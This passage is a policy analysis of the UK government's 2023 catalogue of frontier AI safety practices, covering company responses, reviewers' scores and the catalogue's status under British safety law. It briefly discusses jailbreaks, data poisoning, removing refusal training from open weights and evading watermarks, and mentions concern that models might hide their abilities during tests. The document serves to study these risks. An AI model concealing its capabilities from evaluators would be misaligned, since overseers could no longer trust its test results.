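Filters act on what a finished model does. Data controls come earlier and try to affect what it learns. Before collecting data, a developer should check that it has a legal basis for using it, consider copyright, and think about whether it needs so much. It should then audit the data for several kinds of problem:

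- information that could add to dangerous capabilities, such as instructions for making weapons
- private or sensitive information, which users might later extract from the model
- bias and misinformation
- harmful content, such as child sexual abuse material or hate speech

Frontier datasets are too large for people to read, so DSIT recommended automated classifiers with human checks. It suggested bringing in specialists for subjects such as biological research, where a layperson might miss the danger. It also wanted audits of the much smaller datasets that developers and their customers use for fine-tuning, because these have a disproportionate effect on a model's behaviour.

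Audits of training data are particularly useful before training, when there is no model to test. If tests later reveal a dangerous capability, the developer can go back to the data to see what contributed to it.

Developers can remove harmful data from a model's training set, or they might instead label some of it and use it to teach the model which requests to refuse. The UK government acknowledged that removal has limits, because a model may infer the missing information or find it elsewhere. For example, a model that knows a lot of general chemistry might be able to fill in a missing step. The government therefore treated removal as one layer of defence alongside filters and fine-tuning.

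The list of things to look for leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker plants data to corrupt the model. DSIT mentioned poisoning under security and vulnerability reports, but gave little advice on preventing it. The NCSC had been more practical, suggesting having several people label the same item, checking labels at random, and never giving one labeller access to most of a dataset. It considered most techniques for finding poisoned data too untested to recommend except as a last resort.

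DSIT also wanted outsiders to audit training data. Developers regard that data as valuable property, so DSIT offered two compromises. Auditors could work with a synthetic dataset from which the developer has removed sensitive information, or they could examine the real data through a system that protects privacy. The second seems much better, because an auditor can't tell from a synthetic dataset whether the original contained the material the developer removed.

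### What remains when a developer publishes the weights

Most of the misuse practices depend on the developer running the model. The UK government said that a developer that publishes the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, could not use many of them. Such a developer could still try to enforce the licence, but it would have to find the people who break it.

| Safeguard | Model behind an API | Published weights |
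|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | The developer applies them to every request | Users can run the model without them |
| Training to refuse | Users may get around it with a jailbreak | Users may also remove it with further training |
| Identity checks and bans | The developer can close an account | Anyone with a copy can pass it on |
| Monitoring | The developer can see patterns of misuse | The developer can't see use on other people's machines |
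| Rapid withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Removing dangerous training data | The effect stays in the model | The effect stays, but users can train the model on similar data |

The last row suggests that data controls matter more for open-weight models than for other models, because they are among the few safeguards that come with the weights. DSIT did not make this connection.

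DSIT saw safety benefits in publishing low-risk models. For higher-risk models it described the advantages of an API and left the decision to the developer, without saying how much risk would be too much. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), by MIRI, a research institute that wants an indefinite halt to progress towards human-level AI, objected to this. It argued that publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model would effectively guarantee human extinction, and wanted the government to say explicitly that open release could not continue forever. That is a much stronger claim than DSIT was willing to make. But even without accepting MIRI's forecast, DSIT could have asked developers to name a level of risk at which they would stop publishing weights, and its own process on thresholds gave them a way to do so.

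A company that never publishes its model weights can still lose control of them. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Control of weights has also become a more pressing issue as open-weight models have improved. In cyber tests reported in 2026, AISI found DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier.

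### Reporting flaws that may have no fix

Outsiders often find flaws that a developer has missed. In ordinary software, a researcher typically reports a flaw to the company privately and publishes it after a delay, which gives the company time to fix it and a reason to do so quickly. Many companies also pay for reports through bug bounty programmes.

The UK government gave two reasons why the software industry's approach to disclosing vulnerabilities doesn't transfer directly to AI models. A software company can usually correct faulty code, but an AI developer may not know how to fix a flaw in a model, so publishing the flaw could mostly help attackers. It is also hard to say in advance what counts as a flaw. The government's list includes jailbreaks, the theft of private data, biased answers and a healthcare chatbot that gives patients wrong information. A bounty programme has to decide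 which of these it will pay for, and almost any bad answer could fit the list.

DSIT therefore asked developers for a broad reporting process that is public and easy to use, and for rules on who learns about a flaw. If a fix would take a very long time or is impossible, the developer might tell governments, the police and affected companies but not the public. Not telling the public is reasonable in such cases, but it removes the deadline that makes software companies act. The closest DSIT came to replacing that deadline was to say that heavy restrictions on a model's use might be justified if the flaws remain and its capabilities are dangerous enough.

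The UK document contains no request for developers to pay for vulnerability reports, although the White House commitments had included bounties, contests or prizes. Legal protection for researchers appears only in the security process, so someone reading about vulnerability reports could easily miss it.

Flaws now look somewhat more fixable than DSIT feared. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, wrote that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, even though researchers keep finding new ones. They thought the weak point was reporting, because researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies what they had found. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined a broader group of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw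 and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint project with the NCSC, explored how to adapt software vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards.

### Labels for AI-generated content

DSIT was least confident about labelling. It asked developers only to research or explore techniques in all three practices, not to put them into use. Companies had gone further for sound and images in the White House commitments, where they promised to develop and deploy labels and to build tools for checking whether their own systems had produced something. DSIT extended the idea to text, which is harder to label.

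A watermark is a hidden pattern that a detector can recognise. A developer can watermark text by making the model slightly more likely to choose certain words. Suppose these favoured words make up half of ordinary writing, and the watermark raises their share to 60%. A 20-word message would then contain about 12 favoured words instead of the 10 expected by chance, a difference that could easily be accidental. A 1,000-word essay would contain about 600 instead of 500, which would almost never happen by accident. This is why the UK government noted that a detector needs a long enough passage. If someone has another model paraphrase the essay, that may replace enough of the favoured words to hide the pattern.

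Publishing a watermark detector would let more people check content, but it would also let a forger keep editing the content until the detector no longer found the watermark. DSIT advised developers to think about how widely they share such tools.

The alternative is a database of a model's outputs that auditors or regulators could search. To protect privacy, the developer could store only a hash of each item, a short code calculated from its content. However, an ordinary hash can only identify exact copies, because changing a single word or pixel produces a different hash. DSIT also hoped for common standards, so that one search could cover every developer's database.

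"Emerging processes for frontier AI safety" acknowledged that people could get around any of these methods and that none was certain to work at scale. It suggested that using several together could make deception slower and more expensive. That may be enough to deter a casual user of a popular service, but a well-funded propaganda operation can pay for the extra work.

### Research and the problem of checking compliance

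The research process begins with a request to "conduct research to advance AI safety". DSIT listed ten areas, including interpretability (understanding how a model works internally), resistance to attack, privacy, false answers and crime. It didn't say how much money or computing power a developer should spend, or what share of its researchers should work on safety, so a company that published one paper on reducing false answers could say it had complied.

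MIRI objected to the phrase "identify and address the emerging risks". It thought the wording implied that developers could deal with problems as they appeared, when careful research might show that they needed to abandon their whole approach. It would have preferred a direct request for technical research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. DSIT included alignment as only one of the ten areas.

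Under the other research practices, developers who foresee a serious harm should try to have defensive tools ready by the time they release the system, and it may be important to delay the release until the tools are ready. Developers should also work with outside researchers and internet platforms to study AI's effects on employment and misinformation, and shouldn't refuse a researcher access because they expect criticism. They should publish their results unless doing so could cause harm.

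Outsiders can check some of the practices more easily than others, and the clearest contrast is between the general request for research and the practice on withdrawing a model.

| | Prepare for rapid withdrawal | Conduct research to advance AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence a reviewer could request | Who can approve it, what would trigger it, the time allowed and the results of the last drill | A list of projects or papers |
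| A clear failure | Nobody knows who can approve it, or the drill takes longer than planned | Doing no safety research at all |
| What DSIT left open | How fast a withdrawal should be and how often to practise | How much research, on which problems and to what standard |

Even the withdrawal practice sets no minimum speed or rehearsal frequency, so a company could meet it with a slow procedure that it rehearses once every few years, though a reviewer could at least find out how slow the procedure is.

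Similar problems affected the White House commitments from which DSIT took the research process. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split those commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and had two people answer them separately for 16 companies. Before discussion, the two agreed on only about three quarters of the answers, largely because the wording was ambiguous. Wang and colleagues singled out "advancing AI safety research" as one of the hardest phrases to judge.

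Even a clearly worded practice is hard to check from outside if the evidence stays inside the company. A developer may rehearse withdrawals every month without disclosing it, and DSIT didn't ask companies to publish the results of drills. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues checked the companies' published policies and found that all of them met the practice on safety research but none met the one on withdrawal.

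## How companies answered and how reviewers scored them

The companies wrote their policies in reply to a letter from the Technology Secretary. Anthropic sent the government the answers in *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) on 5 October, 22 days before DSIT published its catalogue of 42 practices. Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that the letter covered seven areas of safety, while Anthropic and Microsoft replied on nine. DSIT showed companies the catalogue before publication, but it isn't clear how closely the letter's questions matched the final practices. Reviewers who scored the policies against the catalogue were therefore partly testing how well the companies had guessed what the government wanted them to cover.

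To some extent, the UK government expected people to use the catalogue this way. It described the document as a guide to what a good policy might look like, but said that companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them.

### Existing work and new plans

Most of the text described things the companies were already doing. Microsoft introduced its 24-page answer in a blog post called *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), and the answer links its sections to the promises made in July. OpenAI (2023) devoted much of its answer to tests of GPT-4 conducted before its release. In one test, experts asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines questions relevant to weapons of mass destruction. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone obtain such a weapon but could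 save them time.

Google DeepMind gave one of the clearest accounts of an internal procedure. A team that wants to use a dataset, including to train a frontier model, must send a request to a dedicated data team. Research, ethics, security, commercial and legal staff then help review the data's origins, content and licence, and the company may filter the data before training. This account is more useful than a general promise to handle data responsibly because an outsider could ask to see the record of such a review.

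The newest material covered responsible capability scaling and consisted mostly of plans. Google DeepMind was exploring a scheme that would assign each frontier model a risk category before training, based on how similar models turned out, with some allowance for error. During training, staff would check that the model wasn't doing much better than predicted. After training, the company would apply the safeguards for the original category. A team that wanted looser safeguards would have to submit the model to an expert committee, which would review test results and other evidence.

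Google DeepMind's scheme has an advantage over Anthropic's, which moved a model up a level when tests showed warning signs. If a test missed a dangerous capability, Anthropic's weaker safeguards stayed in place. Google DeepMind would start from a forecast and ask for evidence before relaxing safeguards. But a forecast that was too low could still put a model in the wrong category, and the company gave examples of safeguards without defining the categories. It also thought that models at the time were unlikely to need these safeguards.

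OpenAI announced a Risk-Informed Development Policy that it had not yet published, and a new team to lead the work. It avoided the word "scaling" because a better algorithm can make a model much more capable without making it bigger. It published the policy in December as the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI would rate each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. It would release only models rated medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it couldn't bring the risk below critical.

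Microsoft offered OpenAI's models to its own customers and referred readers to OpenAI for details of how it developed them. Microsoft also described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and any model that reached them, as GPT-4 did, had to go through the board before release. So a kind of threshold was already in use two years before Anthropic published its policy. It was narrower than what DSIT wanted, because the board decided whether to release a model, not whether to train it. Microsoft also supported international licensing for developers of highly capable models, which went further than British ministers did on regulation.

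The remaining answers contained less new material. Anthropic had already published its scaling policy in September, and some of its other replies were very brief. *Security controls including securing model weights*, for example, is a few sentences long and links to an existing blog post. Meta (2023) reported on its evaluations, red teaming and information sharing, again citing the White House commitments. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) covered risk assessment, security and research, in less detail than most of the others. Inflection joined the list late, and the reviewers who ranked the companies that week left it out.

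### The Leverhulme Centre's scores

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues published their ranking through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence on 31 October, four days after the policies appeared, and called it a rapid review. A group of 15 people with backgrounds in AI safety, regulation, forecasting and language model security compared six policies with the 42 practices. The reviewers called these best practices, although DSIT had not.

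A policy earned 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it might have met and 0 for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score. The group then converted the percentage scores into letter grades, from A for 90% or more to F for less than 50%. The points in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Grade | Where it did well | Where it mainly lost points |
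|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Responsible capability scaling | Data controls |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Fairly even; its data requests stood out | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Security | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Safety research | Responsible capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Physical security of data centres | Reporting and information sharing |
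| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Safety research | Security and misuse |

All six companies failed to meet several practices, including rapid withdrawal of a model and outside scrutiny of training data, and none did particularly well on sharing information with governments. Every company met some practices, including safety research, which the reviewers suspected DSIT had worded too vaguely. They concluded that companies needed to publish scaling policies as a priority, and that regulation would be necessary to make companies follow the practices.

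### What the percentages measure

The ranking is less precise than it looks. OpenAI finished one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and a single reviewer could have closed that gap by reading a vague sentence more generously and changing a "maybe" to a "meets". Amazon and Meta scored far enough below the others that their position is fairly certain.

Because a "maybe" earned half-marks, the percentages also don't give the share of practices that a company met, although the review's introduction treats them that way. Anthropic could have reached its 69 points by clearly meeting 34 practices, getting a "maybe" on one and failing seven, or by clearly meeting 27 and getting a "maybe" on the other 15. It therefore clearly met between 64% and 81% of the practices.

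A more basic limitation is that the reviewers scored what companies wrote, not what they did. Anthropic seems to have thought the government was asking about its users' data, so it lost points for not describing how it collected or audited training data. Those low marks are little evidence of how it handled training data. A company could also have gained points by describing a procedure that its staff ignored.

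The reviewers' treatment of Microsoft is also questionable. They wrote that its section on scaling "simply refers" to OpenAI's unfinished policy, but the section also describes the Deployment Safety Board and its capability thresholds, which deserve some credit. They also wanted Microsoft to show more commitment to measures such as multi-party authorisation, which prevents any one person from accessing the weights alone. That is good advice, and Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* had called a similar control necessary for advanced AI. But DSIT had left it out of the catalogue, so the reviewers were partly applying their own standard.

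Meta's score reflects its decision to publish the weights of its Llama models more than a series of oversights, because Meta could not follow many of the misuse practices once the weights were public. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledged this and quoted DSIT's passage on it. Marking a company down for a release that rules out safeguards is reasonable, but the scoring could count the same decision against Meta under several of the six misuse practices, and possibly again under security.

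Every practice counted equally in the scoring, so a developer could make up for having no plan to pause a dangerous training run by having a good policy on labelling images. Equal scoring also meant that the weight of each process depended on how many practices DSIT had divided it into. Security supplied 16 of the 84 points, twice as many as model evaluations and red teaming.

Different weights could widen the gap between companies. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic earned all 14 points for scaling and OpenAI earned 4. If those seven practices counted double, the maximum would rise to 98, Anthropic would move from 82% to 85%, and OpenAI would drop from 74% to 67%. The gap between them would grow from 8 percentage points to 18. But choosing weights also requires judgement, and with equal weights, at least nobody can accuse the reviewers of choosing them to favour a company. The reviewers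 also published their spreadsheet so that readers could change the scores.

Later projects dealt with some of these problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) used 65 weighted criteria. The July 2026 AI Safety Index added a company survey to the public evidence, but only five of the nine companies completed it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

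The scores also went out of date quickly. OpenAI had lost most of its points because it had not published its scaling policy, and the reviewers wondered whether the policy would include thresholds set in advance, safeguards for each threshold and preparations to pause. OpenAI's December framework had at least the first two, and a rule for stopping development. OpenAI needed only two more points to pass Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

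### A closer look at the top score

Anthropic's score of 82% did not show whether its scaling policy was good enough or merely the only one. Anderson-Samways and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined that question in March 2024. They discussed, without giving scores, how far the policy followed the recommendations they considered essential, so that other companies could learn from it.

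The reviewers praised Anthropic for combining tests of current models with forecasts of future ones, which helps because forecasts are unreliable and tests may come too late. They also liked that Anthropic had set itself results to achieve and not only steps to follow. For an ASL-4 model, it would have to produce positive evidence of safety, and a failure to find danger would not be enough. But the reviewers doubted that anyone could yet produce such evidence, because they worried that models might hide their abilities.

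The most surprising gap was in telling governments when a model met a risk threshold. Anthropic's policy mentioned consulting governments only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, the consultation was meant to loosen Anthropic's own restrictions so that its AI could help with the defence. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted Anthropic to report every test result above a set level of risk. They also found little about monitoring after release beyond automated detection, and suggested a security team on duty around the clock, as many large companies already have.

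In their boldest argument, they compared Anthropic's thresholds with limits in other dangerous industries. In a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 or more people, the maximum tolerated frequency ranged from one in 10,000 per year to one in ten billion per year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the first limit in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The second applied to hazardous sites in the Czech Republic.

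Research from 2017 had put the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster that deadly, without help from AI, at more than 1%. Because Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 threshold for misuse depended on the risk from other sources, AI would have to add about one percentage point to that yearly chance before the ASL-4 safeguards were required. That is a hundred times the most tolerant limit in the survey. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively proposed setting the ASL-4 threshold within the industrial range and the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower.

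The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. Industrial limits normally apply to a plant with its safety systems working, whereas an ASL threshold marks the point where a model needs stronger safeguards, and a model can cross it without anyone accepting the full risk. Anderson-Samways and colleagues applied the industrial limits to risk before safeguards, which makes the limits much stricter. Nobody could measure a risk of one in a million per year for a new kind of AI model either, and they admitted that very low probabilities are hard to measure. But they exposed a real weakness, because Anthropic had not said how much risk it would tolerate just below ASL-4, and its wording implied a figure that few regulators would accept for a chemical plant.

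### Soares and Gray's objections

Some observers thought getting the policies published was itself an achievement. *On the UK Summit* called the request for them an excellent development because people could now see which companies were being responsible and press for improvements or legislation.

Nate Soares, who wrote the MIRI essay on the policies, considered most of the government's requests reasonable but thought none of the companies' policies came close to adequate. He would have given every company an F, though he said some deserved "a much higher F grade than others". The failing grades follow from his view that any technical progress towards AI smarter than humans carries an unacceptable risk, but several of his criticisms don't depend on that view.

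DSIT and Anthropic assumed that a developer would keep building stronger models unless a test gave it a reason to stop. Soares wanted developers to commit to not going further unless they really needed to, and to say what would count as a need. He also asked what would happen after a test gave developers a reason to stop. If the leading companies announced that they could not proceed safely, and small research groups were only slightly behind them, a pause at the leading companies would not solve the problem for long. He thought governments needed a plan for that situation, which the catalogue does not include.

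His other main complaint was the lack of independent risk assessment. DSIT asked for outside evaluators to test models, but the company then judges the overall risk. Soares proposed a panel of independent actuaries who would estimate the danger from each company without considering the value of its products. Their estimates could help decide whether a company should continue, or in theory set an insurance premium for it to pay to the people it puts at risk. He didn't explain how actuaries would price an event with no precedent, a difficulty Anderson-Samways and colleagues also ran into. But even a disputed outside estimate would at least give governments something to compare with the company's own.

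Soares also ranked the policies, with help from Matthew Gray, who had read them more closely. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of the rest, and Amazon and Meta last. The main difference from the Leverhulme Centre's ranking is that OpenAI came fourth there. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues checked the policies against DSIT's list, and OpenAI's most important document was missing. Soares and Gray judged how seriously each company took the largest dangers, and Gray gave OpenAI credit for admitting that current training methods would not work on AI much smarter than people.

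An early draft of Soares's rankings placed Microsoft above Google DeepMind. Gray objected that Microsoft never mentioned biological risks or catastrophes, while Google DeepMind openly discussed the possibility that its AI could help someone make a bioweapon, and Soares reversed the order. Gray was wrong on one detail, since Microsoft did promise that outside testers of its future models would look at biosecurity. But that promise is a single sentence in 24 pages, and Gray's broader impression of the two documents seems fair.

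He also criticized Google DeepMind. In its section on monitoring for misuse, the company described how it tracked AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. It reported more than a million users and potentially trillions of dollars in savings for researchers. It didn't say whether it checked for users designing harmful proteins, which the government wanted to know.

Gray doubted that anyone could learn much from comparing such documents. He pointed out that one company offered up to $15,000 for a reported flaw and another up to $20,000, and wondered whether the difference meant anything. He thought reviewers could judge the companies properly only by looking at their track records.

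## Whether the document counts as recognised good practice

The Leverhulme Centre's reviewers described the document's 42 practices as best practices, and ministers told Parliament they had published it to share best practice. The term "best practice" has no particular legal effect. British safety law gives much more weight to "good practice", a narrower term that often determines whether a company has done enough to control a risk.

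### What good practice does in safety law

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 mostly sets goals and leaves companies to choose how to meet them. They must reduce the risks they create "so far as is reasonably practicable", a test specialists call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, explains the test to new staff in *ALARP "at a glance"*, using the 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in Edwards v National Coal Board. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. A company may leave out a precaution only if it can show that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

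This test favours safety more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra round of testing costs a developer £1.5 million and lowers the chance of a fatal accident from 0.5% to 0.4%. If the accident would do £1 billion of harm, the expected benefit is £1 million, which is too little to justify the testing on an ordinary comparison. Under ALARP the developer would probably still have to do it, because a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. But the answer depends on a difference of 0.1 percentage points, and nobody can estimate the risks of a frontier model that precisely.

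Good practice usually makes this calculation unnecessary. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003) defines it as the standards for controlling risk that HSE has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law when a company applies them appropriately to a relevant case. Inspectors compare a company's precautions with those standards. A company that wants to do something different has to show that its own measures control the risk at least as well. Nuclear companies also meet the test in most cases by applying established good practice and standards, according to the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*.

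The effect of following a document depends on what kind of document it is, as HSE (2024) explains for its own codes and guidance.

| Source | Who decides that it is good practice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approved Code of Practice | HSE, with a minister's consent | Following it is enough on the points it covers. If prosecutors prove that a company didn't follow it, the company must show that it complied with the law in another way. |
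| HSE guidance | HSE | Following it is normally enough, but companies may choose another method. |
| Other departments' guidance, technical standards and guidance agreed by industry bodies | HSE, case by case | They count as good practice only if HSE recognises them. |
| Unwritten industry practice | HSE, if the practice is well defined and established | It also counts only if HSE recognises it. |

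The catalogue could qualify under the third row because DSIT is a government department, but HSE would still have to recognise it. HSE normally does this by seeking a consensus among employers, trade associations, unions, other departments, safety professionals and suppliers.

HSE also has criteria for what good practice should contain. It must take account of the risks, the cost of reducing them and the technical feasibility of the measures. It should remove hazards or control them physically as far as possible, and rely on procedures as little as possible. It must also be clear about what companies should do and when it applies. Much of the catalogue would fall short of the preference for removing hazards, because board approvals, incident reports and withdrawal plans are all procedures, though deleting weapons instructions from training data comes fairly close to removing a hazard.

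HSE may expect measures beyond recognised good practice if one event could harm many people and the good practice doesn't fully cover the situation. If a technology is so new that no relevant good practice exists, companies should follow whatever existing practice fits, then weigh the remaining risk against the cost of reducing it. Both situations could easily arise with frontier AI.

HSE uses "best practice" to mean a standard above the legal minimum, so by that definition the reviewers' label would place the catalogue above what the law requires.

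HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 with minor changes in 2003. It describes the earlier versions as historical. But in a general account of its work, HSE says it still relies on the risk framework behind the guidelines, so a major change to the role of good practice seems unlikely.

### What DSIT said about the catalogue's status

The UK government did not present the document as guidance on how to meet a legal duty. It wrote that the document "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted" and called it a "potential menu", without suggesting any particular combination of policies. It published the document "for information only" and recommended that readers get their own legal advice before adopting any safety policy. It also warned that some measures might prove technically infeasible or undesirable.

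The catalogue's voluntary status does not prevent recognition, since following HSE's guidance is normally voluntary too. DSIT's refusal to give legal advice is a bigger problem, because good practice is by definition a way of satisfying the law, and DSIT did not offer the catalogue as a way of satisfying any law. The warning about feasibility is probably the biggest problem. HSE has to consider feasibility before it recognises a standard, and DSIT published the list without settling whether some items, such as labels for AI-generated content, were feasible.

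Other passages suggest a higher status. DSIT wanted to help readers understand "what good policy might look like", and it used the phrase "good practice" several times, including when it referred readers to the scaling process for good practices on risk assessment and when it described sharing information with government authorities. Nothing suggests that it meant the term in HSE's sense. It used the term most firmly in the security process, where it wrote that existing cyber security good practice provides a strong foundation for securing AI. That practice was already established, and a developer that ignored basic network security would have trouble defending itself even without the catalogue.

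DSIT also named ALARP as one standard a developer might use to decide whether a model's residual risk is acceptable, which seems to connect the catalogue to British safety law. A company usually shows that a risk is ALARP by pointing to recognised good practice, but in 2023 a frontier developer had little to point to for risks such as a model's help with biological weapons. It would have had to start from scratch, weighing the risk against the cost of reducing it. An HSE inspector can reject a company's judgement about a factory, but DSIT left both the choice of standard and the judgement to the developer.

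The AI Standards Hub, which the government launched with the Alan Turing Institute, lists "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety" under "Reports, resolutions, and position papers". The listing has no legal effect, but the category is a fair description of the document.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, rated the catalogue more highly, calling it the most comprehensive and detailed list of safety practices to date. To work out how detailed future rules should be, they treated the practices as if they were legal requirements, but noted that they were voluntary. They considered DSIT's list "fairly specific", so they described the practices more abstractly to keep its wording from pushing their analysis towards detailed rules.

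Their conclusions give less support for treating the catalogue as good practice. They wrote that best practices for evaluating dangerous capabilities did not yet exist. They also thought that legislators, regulators and standards bodies lacked the expertise to write detailed requirements for capability scaling, because most of that expertise was inside AI companies. If that was right, a regulator wanting to recognise these parts of the catalogue in 2024 would have struggled to judge whether they worked.

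### Testing two of the practices

HSE recognises standards for particular risks, so it makes more sense to assess each practice separately than the whole document at once. HSE's guidance suggests asking whether a practice is specific enough for an inspector to check, whether it is current, whether it applies to the company and risk in question, and whether a body with enforcement powers has recognised it.

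DSIT asks developers to give outside evaluators a version of the model without safeguards. This is one of its more precise requests, because an inspector could check which version the evaluators received. A company that offered only its public chatbot would not have complied. Full compliance is harder to define, because DSIT added "where possible" and set no minimum time or number of evaluators. A company could give one evaluator an afternoon with the unprotected model and say it had done what DSIT asked.

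HSE expects good practice to change as technology improves or as people learn more about a hazard, but the request is still current. Users can still get around models' safeguards, so evaluators need to know what a model can do without them.

Whether the request applies depends on the risk. The government said in a written answer, published by Parallel Parliament as *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, that section 6 of the 1974 Act covers AI software. That section requires anyone who designs or supplies an article for use at work to ensure that it is safe and to do any testing needed for that. The Act does not specify the tests, so the supplier has to develop sufficient ones.

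The catalogue could help fill that gap. For example, a chemical company might use a frontier model to advise its plant operators. If an operator could get past its safeguards and obtain instructions for disabling an alarm, testing the model without those safeguards would help show how serious the danger was. This argument is much weaker for many of the harms DSIT had in mind, such as a customer using a model to defraud strangers, because they have little to do with safety at work.

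The document does not count as recognised good practice. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can order a company to make improvements or stop a dangerous activity, and it can prosecute in England and Wales, where courts can impose unlimited fines and up to two years in prison. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no such powers. HSE's statement on AI of 31 December 2025 doesn't mention the document. Neither does the current version, in which HSE describes benchmarks for the use of AI as still developing and plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27.

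Expert support alone doesn't make something recognised good practice. Schuett and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 98% of 51 specialists in AI safety and governance agreed that leading laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. That is close to a consensus on outside testing, but the survey statement didn't specify access to a model without safeguards. It wouldn't be enough for a few developers to provide such access either. HSE tells its staff not to enforce a high standard just because some companies have adopted it, and must first evaluate the standard and recognise it as good practice.

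The request to "conduct research to advance AI safety" is a much weaker candidate for recognised good practice. An inspector could not tell how much research is enough. The request is still current, but only because its ten topics are too broad to go out of date. It applies to every frontier developer, but it is not tied to any particular model or danger, so a company can comply and still release a model with no useful protection.

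ALARP doesn't help here either. Deciding whether another £10 million of research is reasonably practicable requires an estimate of how much risk it would remove, and researchers often can't say beforehand whether a project will work. No body with enforcement powers has recognised this practice, and one would probably have to rewrite it first. By contrast, to recognise the request about evaluators, a regulator would mainly need to add details such as minimum access and time.

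### Negligence and the value of a warning

A document that doesn't count as recognised good practice can still matter in a civil claim. To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. The court decides what care was reasonable. Government guidance can be evidence that people knew about a danger and that a sensible precaution was available, but the court doesn't have to follow it. A defendant may also use guidance to show that it did what the government advised.

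American commentary gives some idea of how such evidence might work in AI cases, although British courts would apply their own law. According to Lawfare, American courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* is less encouraging for claimants, arguing that developers are liable only if they leave out well-established precautions that the claimant can prove would have prevented the injury.

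Corporate Compliance Insights' *Negligence AI Can Courts Keep Up* notes that claimants may also cite a company's own policies and public statements as evidence of the care it should have taken. HSE, however, lets a company drop a strict standard it set for itself, provided it still meets the one HSE accepts. If British courts took the American approach, a developer might face more legal risk from the policy it published for the Bletchley summit than from the catalogue.

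Suppose that in late 2024 a developer releases a model after outsiders have tested only the version with safety filters. A criminal gets past the filters and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient is injured and sues the developer.

The patient's lawyers could make a reasonable case from the catalogue. A year earlier, a government department had described this danger, recommended a test for it and explained why the test was necessary. The department had worked with well-known research organisations and shown the text to the leading developers before publication. The developer could hardly claim that nobody had thought of the problem. The lawyers would argue that a careful developer would have read the catalogue and either run the test or had a good reason not to. They wouldn't need to prove that the catalogue was binding or that HSE had recognised it.

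The developer's lawyers would start with the disclaimers. The government said that companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them, and its press release said that best practices for frontier AI were not yet established. The catalogue also mixed existing practices with untested proposals, so an item's inclusion doesn't prove that careful companies were following it. In February 2024 the government made the case for binding requirements on developers, which suggests that ministers didn't think the catalogue had created any.

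The defence could also cite Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024). In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, they described safety cases as a recognised best practice in Britain, where other industries have long used them, but thought more research was needed before anyone could establish best practices for applying them to frontier AI. If a method used for decades still needed that research, newer practices on DSIT's list probably did too.

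The patient seems to have the better argument that the developer should have foreseen the danger, but the developer has the better argument that it met the standard of the time, especially if its competitors didn't offer this kind of access either. The patient would also have to prove that the test would have made a difference, which could be difficult because the developer might say it would have seen the results and still released the model with the same filters. A court could reasonably give the catalogue some weight as a warning and much less as a standard of care.

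The research request would add almost nothing to the patient's case. The lawyers would have to identify a project the developer should have funded and show that it would have produced a defence in time to stop the attack.

### Whether anyone has relied on it

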